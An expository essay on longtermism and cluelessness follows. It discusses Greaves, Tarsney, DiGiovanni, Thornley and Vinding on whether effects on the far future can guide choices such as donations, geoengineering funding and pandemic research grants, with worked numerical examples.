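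Even a very large shift of resources might not make life bleak. Greaves and Tarsney describe one world in which most people work on preventing extinction and live on little more than rice and beans. In another, direct work on extinction risks soon yields little more, and the best further steps are to promote good government, education and prosperity. They think the first world is somewhat less plausible, because real people would burn out or rebel. In the second, what is best for the far future is often close to what is best for people now, so much of the spending could be justified without longtermism.

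### When breakfast matters to the far future

The second question bears on ordinary choices. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a woman who each month gives half of the money left in her bank account to an organisation that works to prevent engineered pandemics, so every purchase she makes affects how much she gives. But most people don't donate to such work, and many choices, such as where to sit at the dinner table, cost nothing.

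A longtermist can reply that, with so much at stake, even a tiny effect on existential risk outweighs everything else. Greaves and Tarsney call this the appeal to astronomical stakes. Thorstad illustrates it with someone who buys a cheaper breakfast cereal and gives the savings to an organisation working on existential risk.

The cheaper cereal is better in this example mainly because you donate the dollar you save. A dollar spent on bednets saves 0.00025 of a life, or about five and a half days of a 60-year life. If the better cereal would have given you as much good as ten extra minutes of life, donating the dollar does about 800 times as much good. You don't need to think about the far future to see this, as long as you would really donate the money.

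A harder test is the same choice made by someone who won't donate. Suppose buying the cheaper cereal somehow raises world income by a dollar, and the usual 0.001% of that dollar, a thousandth of a cent, goes to work on existential risk. A dollar is probably too much, because money spent on cereal is also somebody's income, so the last column of the table assumes a rise of only a cent. The table shows the resulting long-term good as a multiple of the pleasure of the better breakfast.

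| Value of an extra dollar on existential risk, compared with bednets | You donate a dollar | World income rises by a dollar | World income rises by a cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 8,000 | 0.08 | 0.0008 |
| 100 times | 80,000 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 times | 8 million | 80 | 0.8 |
| 10¹⁰ times | 8 × 10¹² | 80 million | 800,000 |

Greaves and Tarsney use "astronomical advantage" to mean an advantage of roughly 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ times. If the advantage is that large, the far future matters more than the taste of breakfast, even if almost none of the money reaches work on existential risk.

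They also describe what they call the many levers argument, a broader argument that Cotton-Barratt suggested to them. Economic growth, population size, education, norms of tolerance and the relative power of states probably all affect the far future, and nearly every choice slightly affects at least one of them. If you buy an expensive breakfast, you save less, which may slow growth a little. If you eat a nutritious one, you may work better and speed growth up. With enough at stake, even these effects could matter more than how the food tastes.

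Greaves and Tarsney say that the reasons for and against faster growth probably don't balance exactly. But to choose a breakfast based on its effect on growth, you also have to know which side is stronger, and they say elsewhere that it is unclear whether faster growth raises or lowers existential risk. For example, if the values of governments and companies tend to improve over time, faster growth might bring advanced AI before those values have improved enough.

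At the highest stakes, a very slight lean would be enough. In the bottom right of the table, if you are 50.001% confident that growth is good and 49.999% confident that it is equally bad, the long-term effect is still worth about 16 breakfasts. But if an extra dollar on existential risk does only 10,000 times as much good as one spent on bednets, even certainty makes the effect worth only 0.8 of a breakfast, so no degree of confidence would be enough. The many levers argument therefore depends on astronomical stakes too, as Greaves and Tarsney recognise. Few people could honestly defend a lean of a thousandth of a percentage point, and someone with no view either way should choose the breakfast she prefers.

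Thorstad accepts that an advantage of ten or twenty orders of magnitude would seem to bring even the choice of cereal within the scope of longtermism. He replies that work on existential risk may not have astronomical value, a claim he defends in other papers. He relies on rapid diminution and washing out to answer the many levers argument, and suggests that doubts about the size and value of the future would help. Greaves and Tarsney, who grant the standard case for longtermism throughout, call both arguments "suggestive but inconclusive". They say it is extremely unclear what numbers to use.

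Thorstad thinks it would be comforting if longtermism had a narrow scope. Greaves has argued that we shouldn't exaggerate how clueless we are in everyday life, and Thorstad suggests this is because the short-term effects of most everyday decisions far outweigh the expected long-term ones. You can then be confident that one option is better without knowing how it will affect the distant future. This reasoning holds if the expected long-term effects are small or cancel out. If they are large and you have serious but conflicting reasons to expect good and harm, it is harder to choose based on short-term effects alone.

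## Solar geoengineering and consequences nobody has thought of

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. A longtermist donor, Lola, might have to decide whether to fund a campaign for doing this on a large scale. Climate models provide some information about temperature and rainfall over the next century, but that century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Even a perfect forecast of the climate for the next million years wouldn't settle her choice, because the campaign might do most of its good or harm in other ways. It might start or prevent wars over resources, make ecosystems less resilient, or commit governments to a technology they can't safely stop using. Any of these could change humanity's chance of survival.

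The options Lola knows about probably have other consequences that she hasn't thought of. This is outcome unawareness, whereas option unawareness is not knowing about some of the options. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) also counts consequences that people can picture only vaguely as outcome unawareness. For example, "a war over the climate" covers thousands of possible wars. Most would be terrible for the long-term future, but a few might frighten governments into cooperating, and Lola can't list them all or say how good or bad each would be.

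Everyone overlooks consequences, usually without much harm. If you are choosing a present for an old friend, the effects you miss hardly matter to your aim. In Lola's case, the overlooked effects may determine whether the donation does more good than harm, which is sometimes called determinative unawareness. Greaves and MacAskill give the historical example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages who might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever considering the benefits of bringing the scientific revolution forward.

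### Why the unknown effects may not cancel

Lola knows something about the effects she has missed, so she can't treat good and bad ones as equally likely, as she could with the drive down the road. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that when people intervene with a new technology, the surprises may tend to be bad, which is a reason not to give. But people may also notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing. If so, the considerations she has missed probably favour the campaign. She has no good reason to think that these two tendencies are exactly equal in strength.

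Greaves's name for this predicament is complex cluelessness. Someone choosing between two acts is in it when three conditions hold:

1. She has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would systematically tend to be substantially better.
2. She has some reasons to think the same of the second act.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

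DiGiovanni also argues against cancellation on the grounds that discovering a new consequence should change what you believe about those still undiscovered, so that they no longer balance. But new information normally moves an estimate, so an estimate of zero can be reasonable today even if you expect to revise it tomorrow. In a comment on DiGiovanni's post, Robi Rahman objected that if discoveries reveal a bias in our estimates, we should correct for it and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, with an ambiguous overall effect. His case therefore depends on Greaves's third condition, and the point about new discoveries adds little.

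### A range of probabilities

A traditional Bayesian would tell Lola to weigh the conflicting reasons as well as she can and settle on a single probability. Many philosophers think her evidence doesn't support that much precision. They would represent her beliefs with imprecise credences, which are sets of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence.

Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the campaign will either raise or lower humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. If $p$ is the probability that it raises the chance, the expected change in percentage points is

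$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1.$$

Lola's evidence rules out values of $p$ below 45% and above 55%, but it doesn't favour any value in between. The expected change then lies anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1.

| Lola's evidence | Range of $p$ | Expected change (percentage points) | Better to give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 45% to 55% | −0.1 to +0.1 | No verdict |
| After a slightly encouraging study | 45.5% to 55.5% | −0.09 to +0.11 | No verdict |
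| After a very encouraging study | 51% to 61% | +0.02 to +0.22 | Yes |

The verdicts in the last column come from the maximality rule, which rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the set. At present it rejects neither giving nor keeping the money, but that doesn't make them equally good. If they were exactly equal, the slightly encouraging study would settle the choice, as it would for someone who began with a precise 50%. With imprecise credences the study doesn't settle it, and philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening.

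Ordinary benefits can't settle the question either. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a range of ±0.1 percentage points amounts to ±100 billion lives. Even if the campaign were also certain to save a million people this century, it would still do far more harm than good on some probability functions.

Two options can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap, because the rule compares them one function at a time. If Lola could give to the same campaign in a way that saved one extra life and changed nothing else, that option would be better on every function. In practice, it is hard to find two acts that differ in only one respect.

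### The argument that nobody can compare total consequences

DiGiovanni set out his argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 with three premises about preferences based on an impartial comparison of everything an act might cause, anywhere and at any time.

His normative premise is that you are justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds only if you can in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act seems good or follows a sensible rule. He puts "expect" in scare quotes and admits that it isn't clear exactly what he means by it. He can't mean a probability above 50%, since he thinks any such number would be arbitrary.

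His conceptual premise is that if your picture of the consequences is too coarse, you have no grounds for expecting either act to turn out better, or for expecting them to turn out equally good. You shouldn't assign precise expected values, because you would have no reason to pick one number over many others. You also shouldn't always force yourself to make a best guess.

The empirical premise is that our picture of the consequences is this coarse for any two acts. It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni stresses that this doesn't make everything pointless, because people can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate.

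The earlier posts contain most of the defense of the empirical premise. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) proposes a version of expected value for people who know they are unaware of some possibilities. One strategy counts as better than another only if its expected value is higher under every plausible way of filling in the gaps. DiGiovanni expects a strategy's value to vary enormously across these ways, because what we know puts few limits on what we don't know. The possibilities that occur to us are also a biased sample, since we may tend to notice the ones we find interesting.

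DiGiovanni thinks you can still trust your judgement in daily life when you understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. For example, you know roughly what a sandwich does to your body, and you have eaten thousands of them. Lola has no comparable knowledge of how a geoengineering campaign would affect the next million years, and nobody has a record of success in predicting such effects. DiGiovanni finds our record so far discouraging, because people trying to do the most good have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

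One critic, Richard Ngo, points out that we are unaware of many things in simple decisions too, yet we don't consider ourselves clueless there. DiGiovanni replies that there is a principled threshold. Two acts become incomparable when the result of comparing them depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That threshold is reasonable, but deciding which cases cross it takes judgement.

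Suppose you could press a button that would certainly end humanity. If you think survival is good overall, you are justified in not pressing it. Now suppose you could stop a group of expert bioengineers who are trying to cause extinction with a pandemic. Stopping them could conceivably do harm, because a failed attempt might teach humanity to be more careful, but the danger seems much greater than the value of that lesson. Next, suppose you could persuade the US government to spend more on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. This might draw attention away from a worse danger, or rivals might see it as part of a plan to weaken them. The right choice becomes less clear with each example, and DiGiovanni's argument requires it to be hopelessly unclear in every decision that somebody actually faces. He gives good reasons to think that this is true of many decisions, but it is much harder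 to show that it is true of all of them, including one as well understood as the original search for asteroids.

The argument has drawn much criticism. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP* (2026), a call for entries to a competition, invited essays attacking its premises, with prizes funded by Macroscopic Ventures. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026) reports that 76 essays were submitted. The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, awarded a first prize and two joint second prizes, but withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. Since DiGiovanni wrote the argument, that decision is better evidence of how its defenders responded than of whether it is sound.

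### Greaves and MacAskill's two replies

Greaves and MacAskill had already discussed unawareness in their defence of longtermism. They reply that every model leaves things out. If Lola had thought of another consequence, she might have reached a different expected value and a different decision, but the same would be true if she had learned an ordinary fact, such as next year's rainfall. They are asking which act is rational given what she knows now, so it doesn't matter that she might later learn more.

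This shows that Lola can act rationally without having thought of everything, but DiGiovanni answers that ordinary uncertainty is different because she can at least say what she is uncertain about. If one act saves two more lives in a drought and another saves one more life in a flood, she can compare the two once she has probabilities for drought and flood. With a consequence she has never imagined, she has no lives to count. She can use her values to judge how good a fully described future is, but not to put a number on what the description leaves out.

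Greaves and MacAskill's other reply is meant to fill the gap. Lola can add a catch-all, a state of the world defined as "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other state. Let $c$ be the probability of the catch-all, $V$ the campaign's average value if it occurs, and $K$ the campaign's average value otherwise. The expected value of giving is

$$(1-c)K+cV.$$

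If $K$ is 10 and $c$ is 20%, the expected value is $8+0.2V$, and the campaign is worth funding if $V$ is above −40. If Lola can say only that $V$ lies between −100 and +100, the expected value lies between −12 and +28, so she still can't tell whether to fund the campaign. The philosopher Joe Roussos objects that proposals of this kind don't explain how to find $V$.

Grant and Quiggin suggest finding $V$ by induction, and the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson present this proposal as a way to narrow the range. Lola would look at similar past decisions and see how the surprises turned out. Suppose she studies earlier attempts to manage nature on a large scale and concludes that $V$ is about −60. The expected value of giving is then −4. If she compares the campaign with new medical technologies instead, she might conclude that $V$ is about +20, which gives +12. In this invented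 example, whether giving has a positive or negative expected value depends on which past decisions she counts as similar.

Lola could defend one of these comparisons and test it if the decision's effects lasted twenty years. She has no past cases for the far future, because nobody has seen how any decision turned out over a million years. Even medieval decisions are still having effects. Induction can therefore help her estimate the surprises of the next few decades, the period she cares about least.

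This leaves the second reply incomplete but doesn't refute it. A Bayesian can say that Lola must have some attitude to the unknown consequences and that a rough number expresses it better than no number. DiGiovanni considers such a number arbitrary, and most of the remaining dispute is about whether it is.

### Whether keeping options open is robustly good

Greaves and MacAskill would probably advise Lola to fund something less dependent on the details. If we don't know what matters most, it seems wise to preserve the ability to find out. Humanity could prevent outcomes it can't reverse, such as extinction or a permanent totalitarian regime, so that later generations could use their better knowledge to decide what to do. It could also leave them more money and research.

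DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions for this to work. Outcome robustness requires that preserving humanity's options makes the future better, once you allow for consequences nobody has thought of. Implementation robustness requires that the particular project preserves those options.

Whether humanity's survival is good depends on how our descendants will treat one another, other animals and any digital minds they create. It also depends on what would happen without them in the parts of space they might settle. A person can be hopeful about all this and still have overlooked something that matters more. Some discoveries could provide evidence that survival is good even to someone who couldn't describe our future, though nobody has made one so far. Suppose scientists learned that civilisations likely to do more harm than good nearly always destroy themselves before they industrialise.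 The fact that ours has industrialised would then be evidence that its survival is good.

Many people will agree with longtermists that survival is good. The remaining difficulty is how to ensure it. Foresters who put out every small fire can let dead wood build up until a large fire becomes unstoppable. Similarly, a government that prevents every small disaster may leave people unprepared for a big one. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Simon Friederich have questioned whether several projects popular with longtermists are more likely to reduce the risk of extinction than to increase it.

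A list of ways a project could backfire isn't enough to show that it probably won't help. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 1% to 5% chance of raising it by the same amount. Throughout that range, the chance of helping exceeds the chance of backfiring by at least 5 percentage points, so the project is worth supporting. That conclusion fails only if the chance of backfiring might be above 10%. Critics who describe backfires seldom give a range like this. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can put an upper limit on the chance of backfires that nobody has thought of. This is much more plausible for a campaign to change public opinion than for a telescope.

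Funding research or saving money for later generations may make their survival more or less likely, so it may not avoid the question of whether their survival is good. These options may look safer because, if people will exist in any case, it is surely better for them to be wise and well informed. But someone who is clueless about the value of survival can ignore the effect on survival only if it is small compared with the benefit of being better informed, and no one has shown that it is.

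Magnus Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, still thinks the case for building this kind of capacity is better than the case against it. He argues that unawareness is itself a reason to build it, because much of its value lies in being able to act on considerations that nobody is aware of yet. DiGiovanni replied in the comments that any concrete way of building it will probably have large side effects, which may matter more than the intended benefit. Vinding accepted that the side effects could be large, but denied that this makes comparison impossible, since it might only make the comparison less certain. His position is more convincing if justification comes in degrees, as he argues in the rest of the essay.

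### Acting on a best guess

The simplest way out is to choose a precise probability and act on it. Lola might say 51%, admit that she could as easily have said 49%, and give to the campaign. Nate Soares defends something close to this. He argues that even if picking a number is uncomfortable, you have to choose, because waiting is also a choice. DiGiovanni agrees that you have to choose, but says this doesn't give you an impartial reason to choose one option over the other. Similarly, having to order at a restaurant doesn't give you a reason to prefer one dish to another.

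Gregory Lewis argues that our guesses about what does good are probably a little better than chance, because forecasters of hard political questions beat chance using much the same kind of thinking. If he is right, a best guess is always worth something. But success at political forecasting shows only that people can judge one sort of question. DiGiovanni sets this success against the possibility that intuitions about the far future follow something other than the truth, such as which ideas are exciting. He finds it unclear how to weigh the two, and says that guessing at the right weights would run into the same difficulty.

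Others try to show that refusing to form precise preferences can leave you worse off. Suppose Lola would rather give $101 to bednets than $100, but has no preference between either of these and giving $100 to the campaign. Someone offers to swap her $101 bednet donation for the campaign donation, and then to swap that for a $100 bednet donation. She has no reason to refuse either swap, but if she accepts both, she gives a dollar less to bednets and gains nothing. An agent with complete and consistent preferences would never make both swaps.

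DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes Lola must treat each offer as if the earlier one had never happened. If she remembers that she could have given $101, she can refuse the second swap. This seems a good reply. His conclusion also implies that Lola wasn't justified in preferring $101 in the first place, at least on impartial grounds, so even if she accepted the second swap, she would lose nothing she had impartial reason to care about. Readers may see that implication as a defence of his view or as a sign of a problem with it.

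### Rules that worked in the past

Lola could also follow rules that have served people well instead of estimating consequences. Someone in 1800 who wanted to help the distant future had never heard of nuclear weapons or climate change, but she would arguably have chosen well by promoting peace, good institutions and careful thinking. Those aims may still be good for the same reason.

Thorstad has defended decisions of this kind in work with Mogensen, who later judged the competition. DiGiovanni objects that you need some reason to think a rule leads to better total consequences, since the fact that it favours giving doesn't explain why giving is better. The record since 1800 provides a reason, but it covers only two centuries. What made peace and good institutions valuable in that time may not determine the value of the next million years. Even if you think past success should count for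 a little, that usually isn't enough to outweigh everything you don't know when the range is as wide as Lola's.

### Leaving out what you are clueless about

A more radical proposal is to stop counting the consequences you can't assess. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin et al., 2025) develops this into a formal theory. Suppose you know that a donation helps a sick child, but you have no idea whether its effects on everyone else are good or bad on balance. According to the theory, you set those other effects aside and help the child. You still have no view about their total, which is different from assuming that they cancel out.

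Their theory has a bottom-up and a top-down version, which can conflict. Suppose an act makes Carol worse off by 1 whatever happens. It also affects Dan and Eve, in ways that depend on a claim $X$ that you know nothing about.

| | Carol | Dan | Eve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If $X$ is true | −1 | +10 | −8 | +1 |
| If $X$ is false | −1 | −8 | +10 | +1 |

In bottom-up bracketing, you consider people one at a time. You can't say whether the act is good for Dan, so you leave him out, and you leave Eve out for the same reason. Only Carol remains, and the act is bad for her, so you shouldn't do it. In top-down bracketing, you look for the largest groups you can assess. The group of all three gains 1 in either case, so you should do it.

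Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, because the bottom-up version can reject an act that produces a better total in every possible state of the world. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), written under the name Impartial Partially, won joint second prize in the competition. It defends the bottom-up version by arguing that only Carol has a complaint, since neither Dan nor Eve can say the act is expected to help them, and a total isn't a person who could be harmed. This argument moved DiGiovanni towards the bottom-up version. But rejecting an act that you know will do more good than harm is a serious drawback, and a donor who cares mainly about total welfare has no reason to accept it.

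Both versions can also rank options in a circle, so that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Kollin and colleagues accept this and argue that people who plan ahead can keep it from making them worse off.

A more serious objection is that the decision can depend on how we group the consequences. Suppose Lola thinks the campaign would do 1 unit of good this century by reducing heatwaves. She expects 5 units of harm to later generations, because the warming would return all at once if someone stopped the programme. The campaign's effect on the risk of war could be anything from −20 to +20. If she lists these separately and sets aside the effect on war, the campaign has a value of −4 and she shouldn't give. But with the same evidence, she could group together everything that happens after this century. That group has a value between −25 and +15, so she would set all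 of it aside, count only the heatwaves, and give.

Bracketing therefore needs a reason to prefer one division over the others. Dividing by person seems natural, since people are the ones an act helps or harms, but the campaign would change who is born, and Mogensen points out that it isn't clear how to identify the same person across different futures. You could, for example, invent a name for whoever turns out to be worst off if you give, and giving would then certainly be bad for the bearer of that name. DiGiovanni prefers to divide by moments in people's lives. Without a good argument for one of these choices, bracketing may bring back the arbitrariness it is supposed to remove.

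### Flipping a coin

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (Thornley 2026), the winning essay in the competition, accepts imprecise credences but argues that some acts are still better than others. In its example, you know so little about a claim $X$ that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. You can choose a bet that saves 100 people if $X$ is true, a bet that saves 100 people if $X$ is false, or an act that saves one person for certain. You can also flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets. The table shows the expected number of lives saved.

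| Option | $X$ has probability 0.5% | 50% | 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if $X$ is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if $X$ is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip a coin between the bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Neither bet is better on every function than saving one person. But flipping a coin between them is, since it saves 50 people in expectation whatever the probability of $X$. So you are justified in preferring the flip to saving one person for certain, and the claim that no such preference is ever justified is false. Thornley shows that this generalises, given some technical assumptions. If an option isn't best on any function, some way of choosing at random among the others is better on all of them.

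Whether this helps Lola depends on whether real options are like the certain rescue. Thornley's example was a $5 donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He argued that no amount of reflection could show $5 to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01, and concluded that some random mixture must beat it. A commenter pointed out that the three donations might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be tied for best. Thornley agreed that his test doesn't work. You have to ask directly whether careful reflection could lead you to judge the act best, or tied for best, of everything you could do, which he says is much harder.

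Thornley recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function in your set, and suggests finding one by using the probabilities you would give if forced to state a number. He remarks that this almost brings us back to acting on a best guess. Clifton thinks that being uniquely best on one function provides very little support for an act, because the same act could look terrible on another function that is just as reasonable. He also finds it odd that you prefer flipping the coin to saving one person but, once it has landed and you know which bet to take, you no longer prefer that bet to saving the one person.

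### Degrees of justification

Vinding instead objects to the maximality rule. Suppose an act's expected value, compared with doing nothing, ranges from −0.01 to +0.99. The rule gives no verdict, just as it gives none for a range of −0.5 to +0.5. Yet excluding the single most pessimistic function might make the whole range positive, and the rule would then clearly favour the act. Vinding thinks it absurd that so much should depend on one extreme function, especially when the boundary of the set of functions is vague.

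Vinding suggests measuring how well justified a preference is. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. Compared with doing nothing, Lola's donation scores 0 at present. After the slightly encouraging study, it scores 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 0.1. A range of −0.01 to +0.99 scores 0.98. On this account, even a small amount of evidence always affects how well justified a preference is.

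Clifton pointed out an awkward consequence of the formula. Vinding answered with an example that uses four probability functions. The "background" is something that neither act affects, such as events in a distant galaxy.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
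| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the background gives B the higher midpoint instead of A, even though it doesn't change the difference between the acts on any function. Vinding says this may be acceptable, since maximality gives no verdict in either case. But Lola's choice could then depend on what she believes about a galaxy she can't influence, which is hard to accept in a theory about the effects of her choice. Vinding doesn't insist on this formula, and another might avoid the problem.

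DiGiovanni has a more general worry about grading. Once unknown consequences count, he doesn't see how anyone could say whether an act's best case is further above zero than its worst case is below it. If the ends of the range are that vague, nobody could locate the midpoint even before a slightly encouraging study moved it.

### What happens to bednets

DiGiovanni's argument applies as much to malaria charities as to geoengineering. Suppose a bednet saves a child, who then has an average person's influence on humanity's survival. The earlier estimate put that influence at about 10⁻¹², which is worth 100 lives when 10¹⁴ are at stake. If a donor has conflicting reasons about whether another person makes survival more or less likely, she can say only that the bednet's total value lies between −99 and +101 lives. She therefore can't conclude that distributing bednets is better than doing nothing.

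A charity evaluator such as GiveWell can avoid this by caring only about health and welfare in the near future, where it has good evidence, but then it isn't trying to be impartial between people alive now and people alive in a thousand years. Bracketing gives a reason to focus on the near future while still holding that later people matter equally, and Kollin and colleagues conclude that it favours near-term work over longtermist work. That conclusion is uncertain. According to Aldred and Tremlett, DiGiovanni thinks a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others. A bottom-up bracketer would have to count these people, and couldn't say whether the gains outweigh the losses.

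Outcome unawareness therefore limits longtermism differently from washing out. When long-term effects wash out, the short-term effects decide which option is best, but when long-term effects are impossible to weigh, no option is best overall, neither the one that is best for the far future nor the one that does the most good this century. So even if accepted, DiGiovanni's argument doesn't show that Lola should have bought bednets.

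What Lola should do depends on which premise, if any, she rejects. If she rejects the normative one because she finds bracketing convincing, she should probably look for causes with clear benefits in the near future. If she rejects the conceptual one and trusts her best guesses, her guess about a project has to include the strange considerations that might reverse the familiar arguments for it. If she accepts all three, she may still give to the malaria charity out of compassion for a child she can help, but she can't claim to know that her gift will make the world better.

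## A million-dollar grant against pandemics

Someone willing to act on her best guesses still has to estimate how long the good she does will last. Tarsney makes this estimate for a foundation with $1 million to give. It can fund public health programmes in poor countries or research on the risk of pandemics from new pathogens. The health grant adds about 10,000 years of healthy life, based on GiveWell's 2021 estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000, with each life counted as 30 healthy years. The research grant has a tiny chance of saving humanity.

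Tarsney assumes that the foundation has precise probabilities and maximises expected value, which sets aside the difficulties that left Lola without a verdict. He also picks numbers unfavourable to longtermism for most inputs, to see whether the research grant still has the higher expected value.

### Lack of power and lack of knowledge

Tarsney distinguishes two obstacles to longtermism, lack of knowledge (the *epistemic challenge*) and lack of power (the *control challenge*), and thinks only the first is a real threat. Someone with ordinary abilities who knew the objective chance of every result of everything she could do would almost certainly find some way to improve the far future. For example, she could write a book of instructions for the people best placed to put humanity on a good course, and include new mathematical theorems, scientific discoveries and surprising predictions that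 come true to convince them. So if the rest of us can't improve the far future, it is because we lack her knowledge.

Ignorance may even explain why so many effects fade. A constitution might last for many centuries if it were strong enough to stop a would-be tyrant and flexible enough to change with the times. If it collapses after fifty years, perhaps its drafters didn't know how to make it both. The distinction between ignorance and fading effects makes no practical difference to the foundation, which has to choose using the knowledge it has.

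### Events that cancel the difference

For Tarsney, the far future starts a thousand years from now. Suppose humanity is alive in the year 3022 only because of the research grant. An *exogenous nullifying event* is a later event, independent of which grant the foundation makes, after which the world is the same whether or not the grant worked. A negative one destroys the civilisation that the grant saved, for instance in a war. A positive one produces a civilisation even if humanity has gone extinct, for instance because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere.

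Let $r$ be the expected number of these events per year. The chance that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. In the *steady-state model*, humanity stays on Earth and each year of its existence is worth the same amount, $v_e$. If the grant raises the probability of surviving to 3022 by $p$, its expected value is

$$p\,v_e\int_0^{T}e^{-rt}\,dt\approx\frac{p\,v_e}{r}.$$

Here $T$ is 500 million years, roughly the earliest time when the Sun might make the Earth uninhabitable. The approximation on the right holds if nullifying events are common enough to occur well before then.

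To estimate $p$, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for all that time. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of the total, so $p$ is 0.01 × 2 × 10⁻¹², or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets $v_e$ at 6 billion healthy life-years per year, about the present level. The grant is then worth 0.00012 life-years for each year that its effect lasts. The effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 life-years from the health grant, so the break-even rate is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ events per year. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that rate.

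In the *cubic-growth model*, humanity starts settling other stars in 3022 and spreads in all directions at a speed $s$, which he sets at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. If $n(x)$ is the number of stars within $x$ light years and each is worth $v_s$ per year, the grant's expected value is

$$p\int_0^{T}\left[v_e+v_s\,n(st)\right]e^{-rt}\,dt.$$

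Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people. He counts about 200 billion stars within 130,000 light years, and far fewer per cubic light year beyond that. $T$ is now 10¹⁴ years, the time when the last stars burn out, but its value hardly affects which grant is better. The break-even rate is about 0.000135 events per year, or one every 7,400 years. The table gives the research grant's value as a multiple of the health grant's.

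| Nullifying events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 4.4 × 10¹² |

Tarsney thinks we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 10⁻², but he sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. Even when the research grant is the better option, most of its value may come fairly soon by longtermist standards. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, 99% of it comes within a million years. He therefore suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists about thousands or millions of years rather than billions or trillions.

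His value for $p$ is deliberately low. He also cites a 2017 estimate by Todd that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which would make $p$ about 10⁻⁷ for this grant. The grant would then be worth 600 life-years per year, and even on Earth its effect would need to last only about 17 years beyond 3022. In the steady-state model, the two estimates of $p$ therefore lead to opposite answers over a very wide range of rates.

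However, as Tarsney acknowledges in a footnote, preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't ensure that humanity survives the other nine centuries before 3022. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the chance of surviving those nine is only 13%, and $p$ is correspondingly smaller.

### Small credences in enormous futures

Nobody knows which model is right or what the rate is, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty strengthens the case for the research grant. Suppose you give only a one-in-a-thousand credence to humanity settling the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand credence to a nullifying rate of 10⁻⁶ or less. The chance of both is one in a million, but in that case the research grant is worth 47 million health grants. It is therefore worth at least 47 health grants overall, even if it does no good otherwise.

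Future people might also surround stars with machines that capture their energy and use it to run simulated minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2003 that an average star could support the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives in this way. If you give this scenario even a one-in-a-million chance, the research grant becomes worth about 160 billion health grants.

The pandemic grant comes out ahead in this calculation because choosing it means giving up at most the value of the health grant, while the possible gain has almost no limit. But its advantage now depends on extremely small probabilities. The chance that the grant saves humanity and that we settle the stars with a low nullifying rate is 10⁻⁶ × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

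Tarsney suggests a way to measure this dependence. The method is to order each option's possible results from worst to best, cut the same small amount of probability off both ends, and recalculate the expected values. The measure is how much has to be cut before the ranking of the options changes. Ignoring a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ might be enough to make the health grant better on pessimistic assumptions, but on more optimistic ones it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. Tarsney doesn't claim to know how small a probability has to be before we may neglect it.

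In other work, Tarsney proposes a rule that requires you to choose an option only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The total includes everything of value in the universe, so you are very uncertain about it. On a simplified version of the foundation's choice, the rule requires the research grant only if the middle half of your estimates of that total spans more than about 5 × 10¹³ times the value of the health grant. Tarsney thinks it isn't obvious that anyone should be that uncertain, so the research grant could have the higher expected value and still be optional.

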